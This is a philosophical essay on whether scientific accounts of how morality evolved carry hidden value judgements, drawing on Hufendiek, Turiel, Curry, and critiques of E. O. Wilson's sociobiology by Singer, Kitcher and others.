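People who study the evolution of morality have no agreed definition of it to start from, whereas those who study alarm calls can agree on which noises are alarm calls before asking how they evolved. Morality might have begun when our ancestors started to care for one another, when they first felt guilt, or when they could argue about a rule. These events may lie many millions of years apart, and we can't determine from evidence about the past which of them to call the beginning of morality. Researchers have to decide, and their decision may depend on what they value most. A value can then enter through the definition of morality, before anyone has argued from "is" to "ought".

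### Mixed claims

Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, describes this problem as it arises in several sciences. By her full definition, a hypothesis is a mixed claim if it meets two conditions:

1. It is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation.
2. The definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgement about the nature of that variable.

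A prudential judgement is about what is good for a person. A scientist's preference for simple or coherent theories does not make a hypothesis mixed.

One of her examples is the claim that long commutes go with lower wellbeing. The length of a commute is easy to measure, but psychologists measure wellbeing in three ways: as a balance of positive over negative emotions, as overall satisfaction with life, or as flourishing, which includes competence and a sense of meaning. Choosing a measure means taking a view on what it is for a life to go well, and the choice can change the result. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that a high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional wellbeing. Whether economic growth makes people better off therefore depends partly on which measure we use.

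A scientist can make this choice without noticing. They may use a life-satisfaction questionnaire only because the founders of the research programme did, but the results still depend on the founders' view of wellbeing. The scientist could not use it to identify someone whose life is going well but who constantly complains about it.

### Four accounts of where morality began

Rebekka Hufendiek (2025), in *Questioning origins*, argues that claims about the origin of morality are mixed in the same way, because they combine a hypothesis about when some ability evolved with an assumption that this ability is what makes us moral. She advises readers to look for the assumption where an author writes most emphatically about the "first sparks" or "ultimate source" of morality.

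In *Braintrust* (2011), the philosopher Patricia Churchland traces morality to the evolution of the mammalian brain. Mammals came to care about the welfare of others as well as their own survival, partly through oxytocin, a hormone that mothers release during breastfeeding and that helps them bond with their young. This part of her account is causal history. She also claims that social desires, such as attachment to family and care for friends, are "at the root" of morality. That claim involves a choice about what counts as moral, because many philosophers would say that a creature isn't moral until it can act on reasons or principles. Hufendiek compares Churchland's emphasis to that of the psychologist Carol Gilligan, who objected when other psychologists ranked a morality of rights above a morality of care.

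Churchland declined to define "moral" precisely. She wrote that the concept has fuzzy boundaries, as "vegetable" does, and that people tend to use "moral" for very serious social matters. Machery (2012), in *Delineating the Moral Domain*, replied that we can describe what a word means even if its boundaries are fuzzy. He thought that because Churchland had not done so, much of *Braintrust* was about social behaviour in general. People care for their houseplants, he pointed out, and many moral actions have nothing to do with caring. Even without a definition, Churchland had to decide what counted as moral when she chose which evidence to include.

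Philip Kitcher starts the story much later, in *The Ethical Project* (2011). He thinks our ancestors had altruistic tendencies but favoured those closest to them, which made it hard to keep the peace in larger groups. In his account, hunter-gatherers therefore began to discuss rules around the campfire, as equals, to correct these failures of altruism. Hufendiek notes that the evidence for such early equality is controversial. But even if Kitcher is right, he has chosen to count these discussions as the beginning of ethics and the older capacity for care as only a precursor. He can accept everything Churchland reports about how care evolved. They disagree about what to call moral, and more evidence about hormones or early discussions of rules would not settle that disagreement.

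In *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), the psychologist Michael Tomasello compares how chimpanzees and children cooperate. He argues that early humans came to see their partners as equally deserving of respect and resources, and that this attitude is "the ultimate source of the human sense of 'ought'". Hufendiek finds it hard not to read this as a mixed claim that puts equality ahead of other values, such as care. That seems too quick, because a sense of obligation is a psychological state, and one can ask what caused it without approving of the cause. Tomasello might be right about where the feeling came from even if equality were worthless. His account is more clearly mixed where he adds that our ancestors thereby became "genuinely, if only locally, moral beings". The word "genuinely" excludes creatures that cared for one another but did not regard one another as equals, and nothing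 he observed in chimpanzees or children requires excluding them.

Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell (2022), in *A Better Ape*, count emotions, norms and reasoning as equally central to morality. This seems to avoid such choices, but their list of core moral norms leaves out purity and authority. They hold that early humans already felt disgust and shame, but that these norms became important only in the last few thousand years, as societies grew large. Hufendiek replies that this claim would be hard to test, and that the list conveniently keeps the norms that suit egalitarian groups and omits those that suit hierarchies.

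The word "core" also needs a neutral restatement. If it means "earliest", Kumar and Campbell are making a claim about dates, which may be true. If it means "most important", the dates don't support the claim because, as Sidgwick argued, when a judgement first appeared has no bearing on whether it is valid.

Hufendiek counts metaethical assumptions as well as ethical ones, which goes beyond Alexandrova's definition. Some philosophers believe that moral judgements depend on emotions such as guilt and anger. If they trace the origin of morality to those emotions, their history relies on a disputed philosophical theory. But the theory does not imply that anything is good or bad, and someone could accept it while thinking that our emotions guide us badly. A history that assumed only this theory would not meet Alexandrova's second condition, although readers would still need to know about the assumption.

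### Turiel's test and Haidt's objection

Researchers could avoid choosing a definition if people everywhere separated moral rules from other rules in the same way. Philosophers have tried to identify what distinguishes moral rules, but they haven't agreed. R. M. Hare proposed that moral rules are universal and override all others. But people can apply rules of etiquette universally too, as an English colonist does when he looks down on anyone, anywhere, who doesn't dress like a gentleman. And most of us think the moral rule against theft can be overridden when a starving person takes some potatoes.

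In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel turned some of these proposals into an experiment. Earlier psychologists had thought that young children see all rules alike, as commands that adults enforce. Turiel and his colleagues told children about one child hitting another, or about a child who wore pyjamas to school, and asked how bad the action was, whether it would be all right without a rule against it or in another school, and why it was wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, most children responded differently to the two kinds of case by their fourth birthday, and often earlier. They thought hitting was wrong everywhere, whatever the rules were, because it hurt someone, but that wearing pyjamas to school was wrong only where there was a rule against it.

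Turiel concluded that moral rules concern harm, justice or rights, and that people take them to hold everywhere and regardless of authority. If all humans distinguished moral rules from other rules in this way from early childhood, a biologist could study the evolution of that ability without taking sides in ethics. The biologist would have to separate moral judgements from non-moral ones, such as judgements about etiquette, but would not have to decide which are correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some researchers in Turiel's tradition offer evidence that a judgement is moral and not conventional, and then write as though they had shown it to be true.

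The psychologist Jonathan Haidt objected that Turiel's definition "does not travel well". In a 1993 study, Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias told Americans and Brazilians about a family who cooked and ate their dog after a car had killed it. As Machery reports, poorer participants in both countries, unlike richer ones, judged disgusting actions like this to be wrong everywhere, even though these actions were neither harmful nor unfair. People in many cultures also treat rules about loyalty, authority and chastity as universal. Haidt concluded that Western psychologists had built their own liberal, democratic idea of morality into the definition.

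Other experiments suggest that people do not always treat rules against harm as universal. In 2007 Daniel Kelly and colleagues asked people about a ship's officer who gave a drunken sailor five lashes. People judged this worse on a modern American ship than on a ship 300 years ago, when whipping was common. Paulo Sousa replied that people who excuse such acts often appeal to the victim's consent or to some useful result rather than to custom. Machery answered that these judgements are still counterexamples, because Turiel predicted that people who think an act wrong because it causes harm will think it wrong everywhere.

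Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, tested more varied groups. They asked 237 adults in five small-scale societies, a Ukrainian village and urban California to rate seven acts, including wife-beating, theft and rape, on a five-point scale. In all seven societies, people rated acts as less bad if the acts had happened long ago or far away, and in four they also did so if a local authority had said the act was not bad. Many of these people may still have thought the acts wrong everywhere, since someone can judge an act less bad without finding it acceptable. But the results make it doubtful that adults everywhere regard harmful acts as Turiel supposed.

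None of this overturns his finding that small children distinguish hitting from wearing pyjamas, or shows that his questions were loaded. "Rules that people think hold everywhere, whatever the authorities say" is a descriptive category, and for some people it includes a rule against eating one's dog. The problem came from adding harm, justice and rights to the definition. A researcher who uses that expanded definition has to say that someone who condemns eating the dog as universally wrong isn't making a moral judgement.

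### Morality as cooperation

Oliver Curry, who defends evolved moral values and counted eight meanings of "naturalistic fallacy", defines morality using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. He holds that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. An interaction is cooperative in this sense if both parties can gain from it. For example, two animals that want the same carcass may both be injured if they fight. If each displays its strength and the weaker one gives way, both avoid injury. Curry therefore counts bravery and deference as cooperative, along with five other kinds of behaviour.

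Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested the prediction that people in every culture consider these seven kinds of behaviour morally good. They used anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies, chosen from six regions of the world to represent humanity as well as possible. They collected 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources, first through an archive's index entries for ethics and norms and then by searching for further relevant passages. Two of them read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. Another person, who did not know the hypothesis, coded the 1,426 paragraphs they had found relevant, and the three coders then discussed their disagreements until none remained.

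| Behaviour | Favourable observations | Societies (of 60) | Initial agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 214 | 47 | 0.52 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 44 | 0.47 |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 43 | 0.66 |
| Being brave | 101 | 32 | 0.65 |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 35 | 0.56 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 9 | 0.14 |
| Respecting property | 218 | 54 | 0.75 |

(The last column gives agreement between the coders before they conferred, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.)

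Of 962 observations, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not intimidated. Seven other passages showed the Chuuk approving of respect for property, so no society simply considered any of the seven behaviours bad. The coders' disagreements have little effect on this main result, because they sometimes disagreed about whether a passage expressed approval or disapproval at all, but never about which it expressed. The figure for dividing resources is low because the authors counted only cases in which people divided something to settle or prevent a dispute, and left out the ample praise they found for sharing in general.

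Another, more worrying coding rule treated the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. These loaded phrases may be the anthropologist's and not those of the people described. An observer could write that a chief's "property rights" extended to the best fishing grounds without having asked whether anyone thought this was right. Curry and colleagues do not report how many observations rest on such phrases alone.

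The definition is largely neutral as a hypothesis about what people praise. We can say that most societies approve of deference to superiors without approving of it ourselves. But the claim that morality *consists* of solutions to problems of cooperation also implies that nothing else belongs to it, and the study was not designed to test that. In a comment published with it, the psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that people also moralise the treatment of the dead, and sexual acts that have no obvious connection with cooperation. The review *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* likewise objects that the theory neglects disgust. In their own work, Curry and colleagues had found moral concern with laziness, gossip, chastity and the behaviour that gods expect, which the seven categories did not cover.

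In reply, they suggested that sexual morality may turn out to be cooperation about sex. They proposed that people might condemn adultery as a breach of contract, and masturbation in men as a sign of failure to attract a mate. They also predicted that people moralise disgust only where it helps to solve a cooperative problem, such as the spread of disease. These ideas are testable, and some may be right. But with seven kinds of cooperation to choose from, almost any rule can be read as cooperative, so it is hard to say what would count against the theory. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban pointed to the ban on selling kidneys, which prevents exchanges that could benefit both sides. Curry and colleagues answered that strategies for cooperation will sometimes have bad effects, especially in new situations such as organ transplants.

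The philosopher David Wong suggested that moral ideals of a worthwhile life may include more than cooperation, such as autonomy or the beauty of a ritual. Curry and colleagues replied that people have many goals, but that separating cooperative goals from uncooperative ones preserves "the ability to distinguish between morally good and morally bad ways of living". This reply goes beyond describing what people praise and makes cooperation the test of how to live, but the 60 societies provide no evidence for that test. An anarchist who refuses to defer to superiors holds an unusual view, but counting the societies that reject it can't show that it is mistaken.

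Similarly, when Curry explained the findings to the public in Quartz's *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*, he said that everyone agrees that cooperating, "promoting the common good", is right. In everyday speech, cooperation suggests working together for everyone's benefit, but the coders also counted taking revenge, favouring one's own group and going to war to defend it as cooperative. A family's neighbours may admire it for avenging a murdered son, but a feud that kills members of both families is hard to describe as promoting the common good.

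### Whether every definition contains a value

Hufendiek concludes that any account of how morality evolved will involve ethical or metaethical assumptions, because no uncontroversial descriptive concept of morality is available. She grants that researchers may yet find one. Edouard Machery and Stephen Stich, who reviewed the evidence in 2022, also think the question is open.

But a definition can be controversial without containing a value judgement. Biologists disagree about how to define a species, and nobody thinks their definitions express moral views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* (2002) explains that a definition of morality identifies what rival moral theories are all trying to capture, and is not itself a moral theory. Researchers can also choose a descriptive starting point. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists*,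 for instance, starts from traditional lists of behaviour thought to bring divine punishment. These lists may leave out some moral matters and include some that aren't moral, but we can establish what is on them without deciding whether any of it is wrong.

So Hufendiek's "inevitably" is too strong. Her cases show that values enter when an author goes on to call one ability or one set of norms the genuine or core part of morality, but not that they enter with every working definition.

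Some researchers would rather drop the word "morality" and study social norms in general, including the simple normative abilities of infants and other animals. Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, surveys work that has led many to conclude that moral judgement is not a distinctive kind of judgement. Hufendiek has little objection to this approach, since a claim about how norms evolved need not be mixed. However, the approach no longer answers the question of how morality in particular evolved. This may matter less than it seems, because researchers can still ask why people feel guilty about breaking some rules and not others, or why children think hitting is wrong even when a teacher allows it, without deciding which rules are truly moral.

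A researcher might also choose a definition of morality for convenience. There is good evidence about how care for the young evolved and hardly any about how practical reasoning did, so it makes sense to study care. Hufendiek replies that the choice still produces a history that favours some ethical assumptions over others, much as a convenient measure of wellbeing does. Whether it does depends on what the researcher concludes. A historian who writes about bread because the records are good has not claimed that bread is the most important food. Similarly, a researcher who reports how maternal care evolved does not have to defend care on moral grounds. A moral defence becomes necessary if the researcher also claims that this is how we became moral or, in the case of wellbeing, if a government bases policy on a measure that psychologists chose because it was cheap.

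### Stating the assumptions

One remedy is to put the definition into an "if" clause, such as "if morality is care for others, it began with the first mammals that looked after their young". Alexandrova considers this remedy for claims about wellbeing, and attributes the idea behind it to the philosopher Ernest Nagel. She rejects it as a general solution because somebody must still choose which definition to study, and because scientists often have knowledge that helps them choose well. For example, developmental psychologists believe that attachment is crucial to a child's wellbeing because they know what happens to orphans in institutions.

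She would keep mixed claims in science, subject to three rules. Researchers should make the value judgements in their methods explicit, check whether their results hold under rival definitions, and consult the people concerned if the results don't hold. Britain's Office for National Statistics did something like this between 2010 and 2012, when it asked the public which measures of national wellbeing to use.

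Hufendiek adapts these rules to the evolution of morality. Authors should say what they take morality to be, and should discuss rival accounts as disagreements about values as well as facts. Most ethical theories accept that avoiding harm and being fair are moral matters, so an account limited to these will be less open to dispute than one that ranks them or rules out purity. Consulting the people concerned helps less here, because morality concerns everyone.

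She takes the anthropologist Christopher Boehm as her model. In the preface to *Hierarchy in the Forest*, he tells readers that he is a democrat, that his heart was in the book, and that he will argue his kind of political stance is ancient. She thinks this leads readers to ask the right questions, such as whether the behaviour he describes is really that old, or really egalitarian. It probably does, though a candid preface does not strengthen weak evidence for early equality.

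She also suggests that Tomasello's book would be more useful if readers took it as partly normative. We could then learn from it which abilities to strengthen in young children if we want them to live as equals. But this advice is already conditional. As with the advice to take the Number 4 train to Grand Central, the psychologist tells us how to reach a goal that we set ourselves. In this case, at least, the conditional form that Alexandrova rejected seems to be enough for what Hufendiek wants.

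Unstated assumptions do the most harm when an author uses the origin of morality to measure moral progress. Kitcher counts a change in moral rules as progress if it remedies failures of altruism, and he seems to use this test because he thinks remedying them was the original function of ethics. Hufendiek objects that this looks circular, because calling it the original function already assumes that settling such failures among equals is the central part of ethics.

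Suppose a society abolishes a rule that families of low rank must serve families of high rank. By Kitcher's test this is probably progress. Someone who included respect for rank among the first moral norms could say that the society had lost part of what morality was for. New evidence about campfire discussions would not settle their dispute, because each decided what counted as ethics before looking at the evidence. If Kitcher instead stated as a moral premise that rules ought to remedy failures of altruism among equals, he could defend it on its merits. Ending the forced service would then be progress if the premise is right, even if those discussions never took place.

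## E. O. Wilson's arguments from biology to duty

Kitcher would have to defend his premise about altruism on moral grounds, but the Harvard zoologist Edward O. Wilson hoped that biology itself could supply such premises. His *Sociobiology* (1975) is mostly about the social behaviour of other animals, but it begins and ends with ethics. In the first paragraph he wrote that philosophers who try to intuit the standards of good and evil consult emotions produced by the hypothalamus and limbic system, parts of the brain that evolved by natural selection. In the last chapter he suggested that scientists should perhaps take ethics away from philosophers for a while so that it could be "biologicized".

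Wilson did not explain what a biologicized ethics would contain. *The Expanding Circle*, by the philosopher Peter Singer (1981), collected the hints he gave. One is a criticism of John Rawls, who had asked which principles of justice free and rational people would choose if they were founding an association as equals. Wilson objected that Rawls's conception of justice did not explain or predict anything about human beings. But Rawls was proposing standards of justice and, as Singer (1984) pointed out in *Ethics and Sociobiology*, did not aim to explain or predict human behavior.

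Wilson also proposed a theory he called "innate moral pluralism". He reasoned that selection acts more strongly against altruism in young children than in older people who have already reproduced, and that women have a stronger genetic interest than men in lasting partnerships. He concluded that no single set of moral standards applies to both sexes and every age. He may be right if a standard "applies" to people when they are inclined to follow it, but the evidence about selection is irrelevant to whether we can fairly judge them by it. We excuse small children more readily than adults because they understand less, not because of how selection acts on them.

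Wilson ends the book by looking forward to a "genetically accurate and hence completely fair code of ethics". A code might be genetically accurate if it correctly stated which dispositions people inherit. To infer with "hence" that the code is also fair, Wilson needed a premise about how a fair code would treat those dispositions, but he did not state one.

### The exchange of 1975

In November 1975 sixteen people from the Boston area, including the Harvard biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, attacked the book in *The New York Review of Books*. Allen, Beckwith and colleagues (1975), in *Against "Sociobiology"*, placed Wilson in a tradition, going back to Spencer, of theories that defend existing privileges as products of nature. Such theories, they wrote, had also provided a basis for American sterilisation laws and for the policies that led to the Nazi gas chambers. They summarised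 his reasoning like this:

1. What exists is adaptive.
2. What is adaptive is good.
3. So what exists is good.

The second line is a bridge premise, and a very poor one. But Allen and colleagues quoted no sentence in which Wilson asserts it. The first line isn't his view either, since they complained that he treated social unrest and hostility to foreigners as maladaptive.

In that complaint they made the better argument that Wilson had only his own preferences as a basis for deciding which behaviour to call adaptive. In biology the word refers to effects on fitness, so anyone who uses it has to show such effects. Wilson had called our responses to other groups "crude and primitive", which expresses a low opinion of those responses but gives no evidence about fitness.

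The critics also thought that his use of "slavery" and "caste" for insects made human slavery seem natural. Wilson denied this in *For Sociobiology* (1975). In his book, he says that only ants and humans practise slavery and explains how the two differ, and he had written in a magazine article that June that the analogy was too remote to yield any moral or political lesson. This refutes the charge that he excused slavery, but it does less to answer the complaint about the metaphor, because readers may make a connection that the writer has rejected, as Herbers's audiences did.

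Wilson also quoted a warning he had published in October in *The New York Times Magazine*. There he called the naturalistic fallacy a dangerous trap in sociobiology and defined it as uncritically concluding that "what is, should be". He wrote that a genetic bias cannot justify continuing a practice, because we live in a radically new environment where following our old biases would be "bad biology" and would invite disaster. His examples were a readiness for war, which may have helped our Neolithic ancestors but could now lead to global suicide, and large families, which once brought security but now damage the environment.

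These are good reasons to resist the old biases, but they concern consequences and would not apply if the environment had stayed the same. The logical objection applies in any environment. Even in the Stone Age, raiding a neighbouring band would not have been right merely because it raised the raiders' fitness. Wilson presented a practical objection to certain conclusions as an objection to the inference itself, which may explain why he could later take a milder view of the fallacy.

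The same magazine article contains a guess that angered many people. The Harvard Crimson's *Sociobiology*, an attack on Wilson, quotes him as saying that men would probably keep a disproportionate role in politics, business and science even if everyone had the same education and equal access to every profession. This forecast could be right or wrong, but either way it doesn't entitle men to that role. Singer observed that if it were right, a shortage of women at the top of a company would not by itself show discrimination. We could still decide that the imbalance was worth correcting.

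### Three values in *On Human Nature*

Three years later, in *On Human Nature* (1978), Wilson was more specific. He predicted a "biology of ethics" that would let us choose a better understood and more enduring moral code, and he suggested three values that it would support. Singer gives Wilson's reasons in two discussions, and we can add the assumptions behind each one.

| Value | Wilson's reason | What we must already value |
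|---|---|---|
| Survival of the human gene pool | Each person is a brief combination of genes from the pool, which soon return to it | The future of the pool, or of the people who will carry it |
| Diversity within the pool | Genius and other exceptional traits come from rare combinations of genes | Genius |
| Universal human rights | We are mammals, who put their own reproductive success first | Individual freedom, or avoiding the dangers of inequality |

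Wilson valued genetic diversity because rare combinations of genes can produce genius. They also produce rare diseases, which he did not count as a benefit of diversity. He singled out genius because he already admired it. According to *The Evolutionary Ethics of E. O. Wilson* in The New Atlantis, he recommended preserving the whole gene pool only until we understand human heredity far better, and left room for eugenics after that. Diversity is then a precaution, and biology doesn't determine which traits a future eugenicist should promote.

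Wilson conceded that the idea of human rights is mostly a recent invention of European and American civilisation, but argued that we will want to give it primary status "because we are mammals". In mammalian societies, he wrote, individuals strive first for their own reproductive success and then for that of close kin. Beyond that, they cooperate grudgingly, for the benefits of belonging to a group. An intelligent ant, he argued, would find individual freedom "intrinsically evil". He also claimed that in technologically advanced societies power shifts too easily for anyone to suppress the mammalian drive for long, so inequity will always be visibly dangerous to the people who profit from it.

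Mammals do differ from ants in roughly this way. But the same description fits a baboon troop in which a few males monopolise the females, and a human dynasty that fills every office with cousins. Someone defending either arrangement could also say "because we are mammals". Wilson thought that hierarchy and favouritism towards kin have deep biological roots too. He singled out equal rights from everything else that mammals do because he was committed to them before he looked at mammals.

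Singer considered whether the passage might explain why people believe in human rights. It does not, because humans have always and everywhere been mammals, while the belief is recent and local. An explanation would not justify the belief either, since slavery has also been widely accepted.

Perhaps, then, Wilson meant the danger of inequity to justify rights. Singer doubted that the danger is always visible, and invited readers to pick their own example of an advanced country whose rulers denied people rights without seeming to notice any risk. His more basic objection was that a ruling group that accepted Wilson's warning could either grant rights to the people it oppressed or find a better way of controlling them that removed the danger to itself. Both responses would meet Wilson's argument equally well, so the argument gives rulers a reason to be careful but not a moral reason to grant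 rights.

### From mixed genes to a duty

The first value, survival of the gene pool, has had the closest logical examination. Kitcher took it up in an essay of the early 1990s, *Four Ways of "Biologicizing" Ethics*, long before his own account of how ethics began. He reconstructed Wilson's reasoning as a step from one statement, S, to another, W. In substance they are:

- **S:** Each person's DNA comes from many people in earlier generations and, if the person has children, will be spread among many people in later ones.
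- **W:** Human beings ought to do whatever is required to ensure that a common human gene pool survives.

S is true. Ten generations back, a person has 1,024 ancestors, assuming nobody appears in the family tree twice. On average, each of them supplied less than a thousandth of the person's DNA. Likewise, someone who hopes to live on through a distant descendant will contribute very little of that descendant's DNA.

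No familiar kind of inference leads from S to W. The step isn't deductively valid, because S could be true even if nobody had any duties. It isn't an induction either. Studying the DNA of some families lets us generalise to other families, but only about how their DNA is mixed. Nor is it an inference to the best explanation, in which we accept a hypothesis because it explains the facts better than its rivals do. W does not explain S, since sexual reproduction mixes people's genes whether or not they have a duty to keep the process going.

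Adding a bridge premise would make the argument valid. The most direct one is that people ought to ensure the survival of whatever pool their genes come from and return to. But this premise is nearly as hard to accept as W, and S does not support it.

Wilson may have meant the milder point that people who care about their distant descendants because of shared genes have almost as much reason to care about everyone else alive at that time, since a family line merges into the wider population. That is a fair criticism of dynastic pride. But someone who learns that a descendant will carry a thousandth of their DNA may just as well conclude that their genes give them hardly any reason to care about the distant future. To rule out that conclusion, Wilson needed the premise that future people matter for some reason other than shared genes, and that premise makes the facts about DNA unnecessary.

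Kitcher also gave a reason to think W is false. In his example, the human gene pool will survive a catastrophe only if the last two people have children, and one of them refuses. That person might refuse because the other has been cruel, or because any children would have miserable lives. Under W, we should do whatever the gene pool's survival requires, so the willing survivor should use force. Most of us would say this is wrong. Human genes mix in the same way in this case, but knowing that doesn't help us weigh the existence of future people against a living person's right to refuse.

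One could weaken W to say only that we have some reason to preserve the gene pool. This avoids the counterexample, and many people would agree with it, but we would then have to know how strong the reason is. Wilson's own list of values raises the same difficulty, since the survivor who refuses is exercising the sort of right that Wilson listed as his third value. He did not show how biology could rank that right against preserving the gene pool.

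### Wilson's milder view of the fallacy

In his March 1979 lecture *Comparative Social Theory*, Wilson (1979) said that the naturalistic fallacy is "much less a fallacy than previously supposed". He still held that innate moral feelings are not automatically good, and that some, such as hostility to outsiders, have become dangerous. He also granted that we might agree to base our moral judgements on something unrelated to genetic fitness. But he doubted that we ever would, because he thought our innate precepts are "our ultimate guides" and that defying them for long would lead to unhappiness, social instability and losses of fitness.

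This is a prediction about which values people can live with. If it is right, anyone who wants a happy and stable society has a reason to avoid certain moral codes. It does not justify inferring "ought" from "is".

Wilson also said that we would have to play our innate precepts like a musical instrument, stressing some parts and suppressing others. He saw one of humanity's dilemmas in this, because we must choose among our innate motives by using values that are themselves among those motives. He named this the "naturalistic paradox". It is less of a paradox if we compare it to other kinds of thinking. We check our eyesight by looking again, and we correct one memory with the help of others. Similarly, a person can use sympathy to criticise a desire for revenge, even though both evolved. But the person prefers sympathy for a moral reason, and that reason can't come from the fact that both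 evolved.

Wilson's argument against incest depends on an unstated moral premise. He called incest evil by almost any conceivable standard, because the children of close relatives have a high rate of developmental abnormality. The bridge premise must be something like "it is wrong to conceive children who run a high risk of abnormality". That premise gives no reason to object to incest between a brother and sister who cannot have children, and it implies that some unrelated couples who carry the same harmful gene would be wrong to conceive. People who think incest is wrong in every case must have another reason.

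Wilson's argument about homosexuality was better. He thought that genes contributing to it might have spread because homosexual people helped their relatives raise children, in which case it would be as natural as heterosexuality. He concluded that nobody could justify suppressing homosexual people on the ground that they violate natural law. This is a sound reply to those who appeal to nature, because it disputes their factual premise. The hypothesis about relatives may well be false. That would be no reason to disapprove of homosexuality, but anyone who had based a defence of it on the hypothesis would need another argument.

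Wilson drew stranger conclusions when he considered the distant future. He said our distant descendants will care only whether we made it possible for them to enjoy health, security, freedom and pleasure, not how well we lived. A brutal dictator who impoverishes his people but happens to leave a healthy environment to a smaller population may look like a hero to them. This forecast of their opinions may be correct, but it is no reason to share them, just as the comfort of a slave trader's heirs is no reason to approve of the slave trade.

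### Singer on explanation and choice

Unlike most philosophers who attacked Wilson, Singer thought that biology could change people's moral beliefs. His example was the sexual double standard. A man can father far more children than a woman can bear (Singer cites records of 886 and 69). Sociobiologists infer that casual sex could add more to a man's descendants than to a woman's, and they think this helps explain why men seek it more and why many societies blame them less for it. Even if they are right, it does not follow that a woman who has casual affairs does anything wrong.

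Singer thought the explanation, if it matters at all, weakens the case for the double standard. Someone who believes in it because it seems self-evident has less reason to trust that impression after learning that natural selection would make it seem so whether or not it was right. He made the same point about the belief that we ought to put our own relatives before strangers. Putting relatives first may still be a good way to live, but now people have to argue for it. This debunking is modest because it removes only the support that a belief got from seeming obvious.

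Singer's main objection to Wilson, as Rottschaefer and Martinsen (1984) summarise it in *Singer, Sociobiology, and Values*, was that an observer can explain and predict what people do by finding the causes, but a participant has to decide what to do. Even if a biologist showed that all our behaviour tends to preserve the human gene pool, someone who heard this could still decide to ignore the gene pool and pursue something else.

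Rottschaefer and Martinsen defended Wilson by arguing that biology and psychology already describe people in terms of goals, and can discover which conditions help a human being to function well. They held that these conditions are objective values, which also motivate us because they satisfy our needs. Their defence depends on what "function well" means. If it means behaving in ways that raised our ancestors' fitness, then jealousy and aggression may be part of functioning well. If it means living a good life, the description includes a value judgement, as Waddington's talk of the "function" of moral beliefs did.

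They were more successful in turning the objection against Singer. He held that reason leads us to give equal weight to the interests of everyone affected, and he claimed to rely only on the facts that we have interests and can take a broader point of view. But people could accept those facts and still prefer their own interests. If the gap between facts and values is a problem for Wilson, it is a problem for Singer too. This does not justify Wilson's three values, but it shows that philosophers, like biologists, can overlook a missing premise.

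Singer asked whether his debunking argument would discredit all our moral judgements if biologists could explain them all in this way. He answered that one would first have to show that no moral judgement has a rational foundation, and he knew of no sociobiologist who had tried.

### Ruse and Wilson on incest and moral truth

The philosopher Michael Ruse joined Wilson in trying to draw that general conclusion. *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (Ruse and Wilson, 1986) begins with what it calls epigenetic rules, genetically based processes of development that make people more likely to think or behave in some ways than in others. One example is colour. Light varies continuously in wavelength, but people see four basic colours. Researchers taught invented colour words to the Dani of New Guinea, whose own colour vocabulary was very small. Volunteers whose new words matched the four basic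 colours learned them about twice as fast as those whose words fell between them.

Ruse and Wilson's moral example is incest between brothers and sisters. Children of such unions more often inherit two copies of a harmful gene, and more of them die young or are disabled. Most societies have avoided sibling incest without knowing this. According to Ruse and Wilson, children who live closely together before the age of about six are later unable to form strong sexual bonds with one another, even when they are unrelated, as with children raised together on Israeli kibbutzim and Chinese girls raised in the households of their future husbands. They infer that natural selection produced this inhibition because inbreeding lowers fitness, and that taboos reinforce it.

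This is an interesting explanation of an aversion, but it leaves out much of the moral judgement. The inhibition applies to people one grew up with, related or not, but the judgement applies to relatives, including a brother and sister who first meet as adults. Two unrelated people from the same kibbutz would do nothing wrong by marrying. Not wanting to do something oneself is also different from thinking that nobody may do it, just as I may dislike liver without condemning people who eat it.

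From such cases they conclude that there are no "genuinely objective external ethical premises". They argue that an intelligent species with a different history might feel certain that cannibalism is right. They add that the evolutionary explanation makes objective morality redundant, because we would think about right and wrong as we do even if there were no objective moral truths. And if there were such truths, they say, we would have no reason to expect our evolved beliefs to match them.

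Kitcher compared the study of morality with arithmetic. Evolution presumably shaped our ability to count and add, and scientists might one day explain how people came to believe that two and two make four. That explanation would not settle whether arithmetic is objectively true or what numbers are. So the evolutionary origin of a belief doesn't prove that the belief lacks an objective basis. The example of the aliens doesn't prove it either, since the existence of creatures that evolved to count badly would not make our sums doubtful.

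Ruse and Wilson could reply that the cases differ. Suppose three lions enter a cave and two come out. An ancestor who thought the cave was empty might be eaten, because one lion was still inside. We have to rely on the correct answer to explain why it was useful to subtract correctly. But we seem to be able to explain why it was useful to believe in a duty to help one's relatives by mentioning only shared genes, without saying whether there is such a duty. This is a serious argument, but it also needs the premise that we should not believe in moral truths unless they help to explain our moral beliefs. That premise is philosophical, and biologists have no special evidence for it.

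Ruse and Wilson also assume that an objective moral truth would have to exist outside human beings, like a divine command or an eternal law. Many philosophers think instead that moral principles are objective in the sense that any reasoning being could be brought to accept them. They may be wrong, but an argument against divine commands does not refute their view. In the preface to the 2011 edition of his book, Singer wrote that he had become more open to objective truth in ethics than he had been in 1981.

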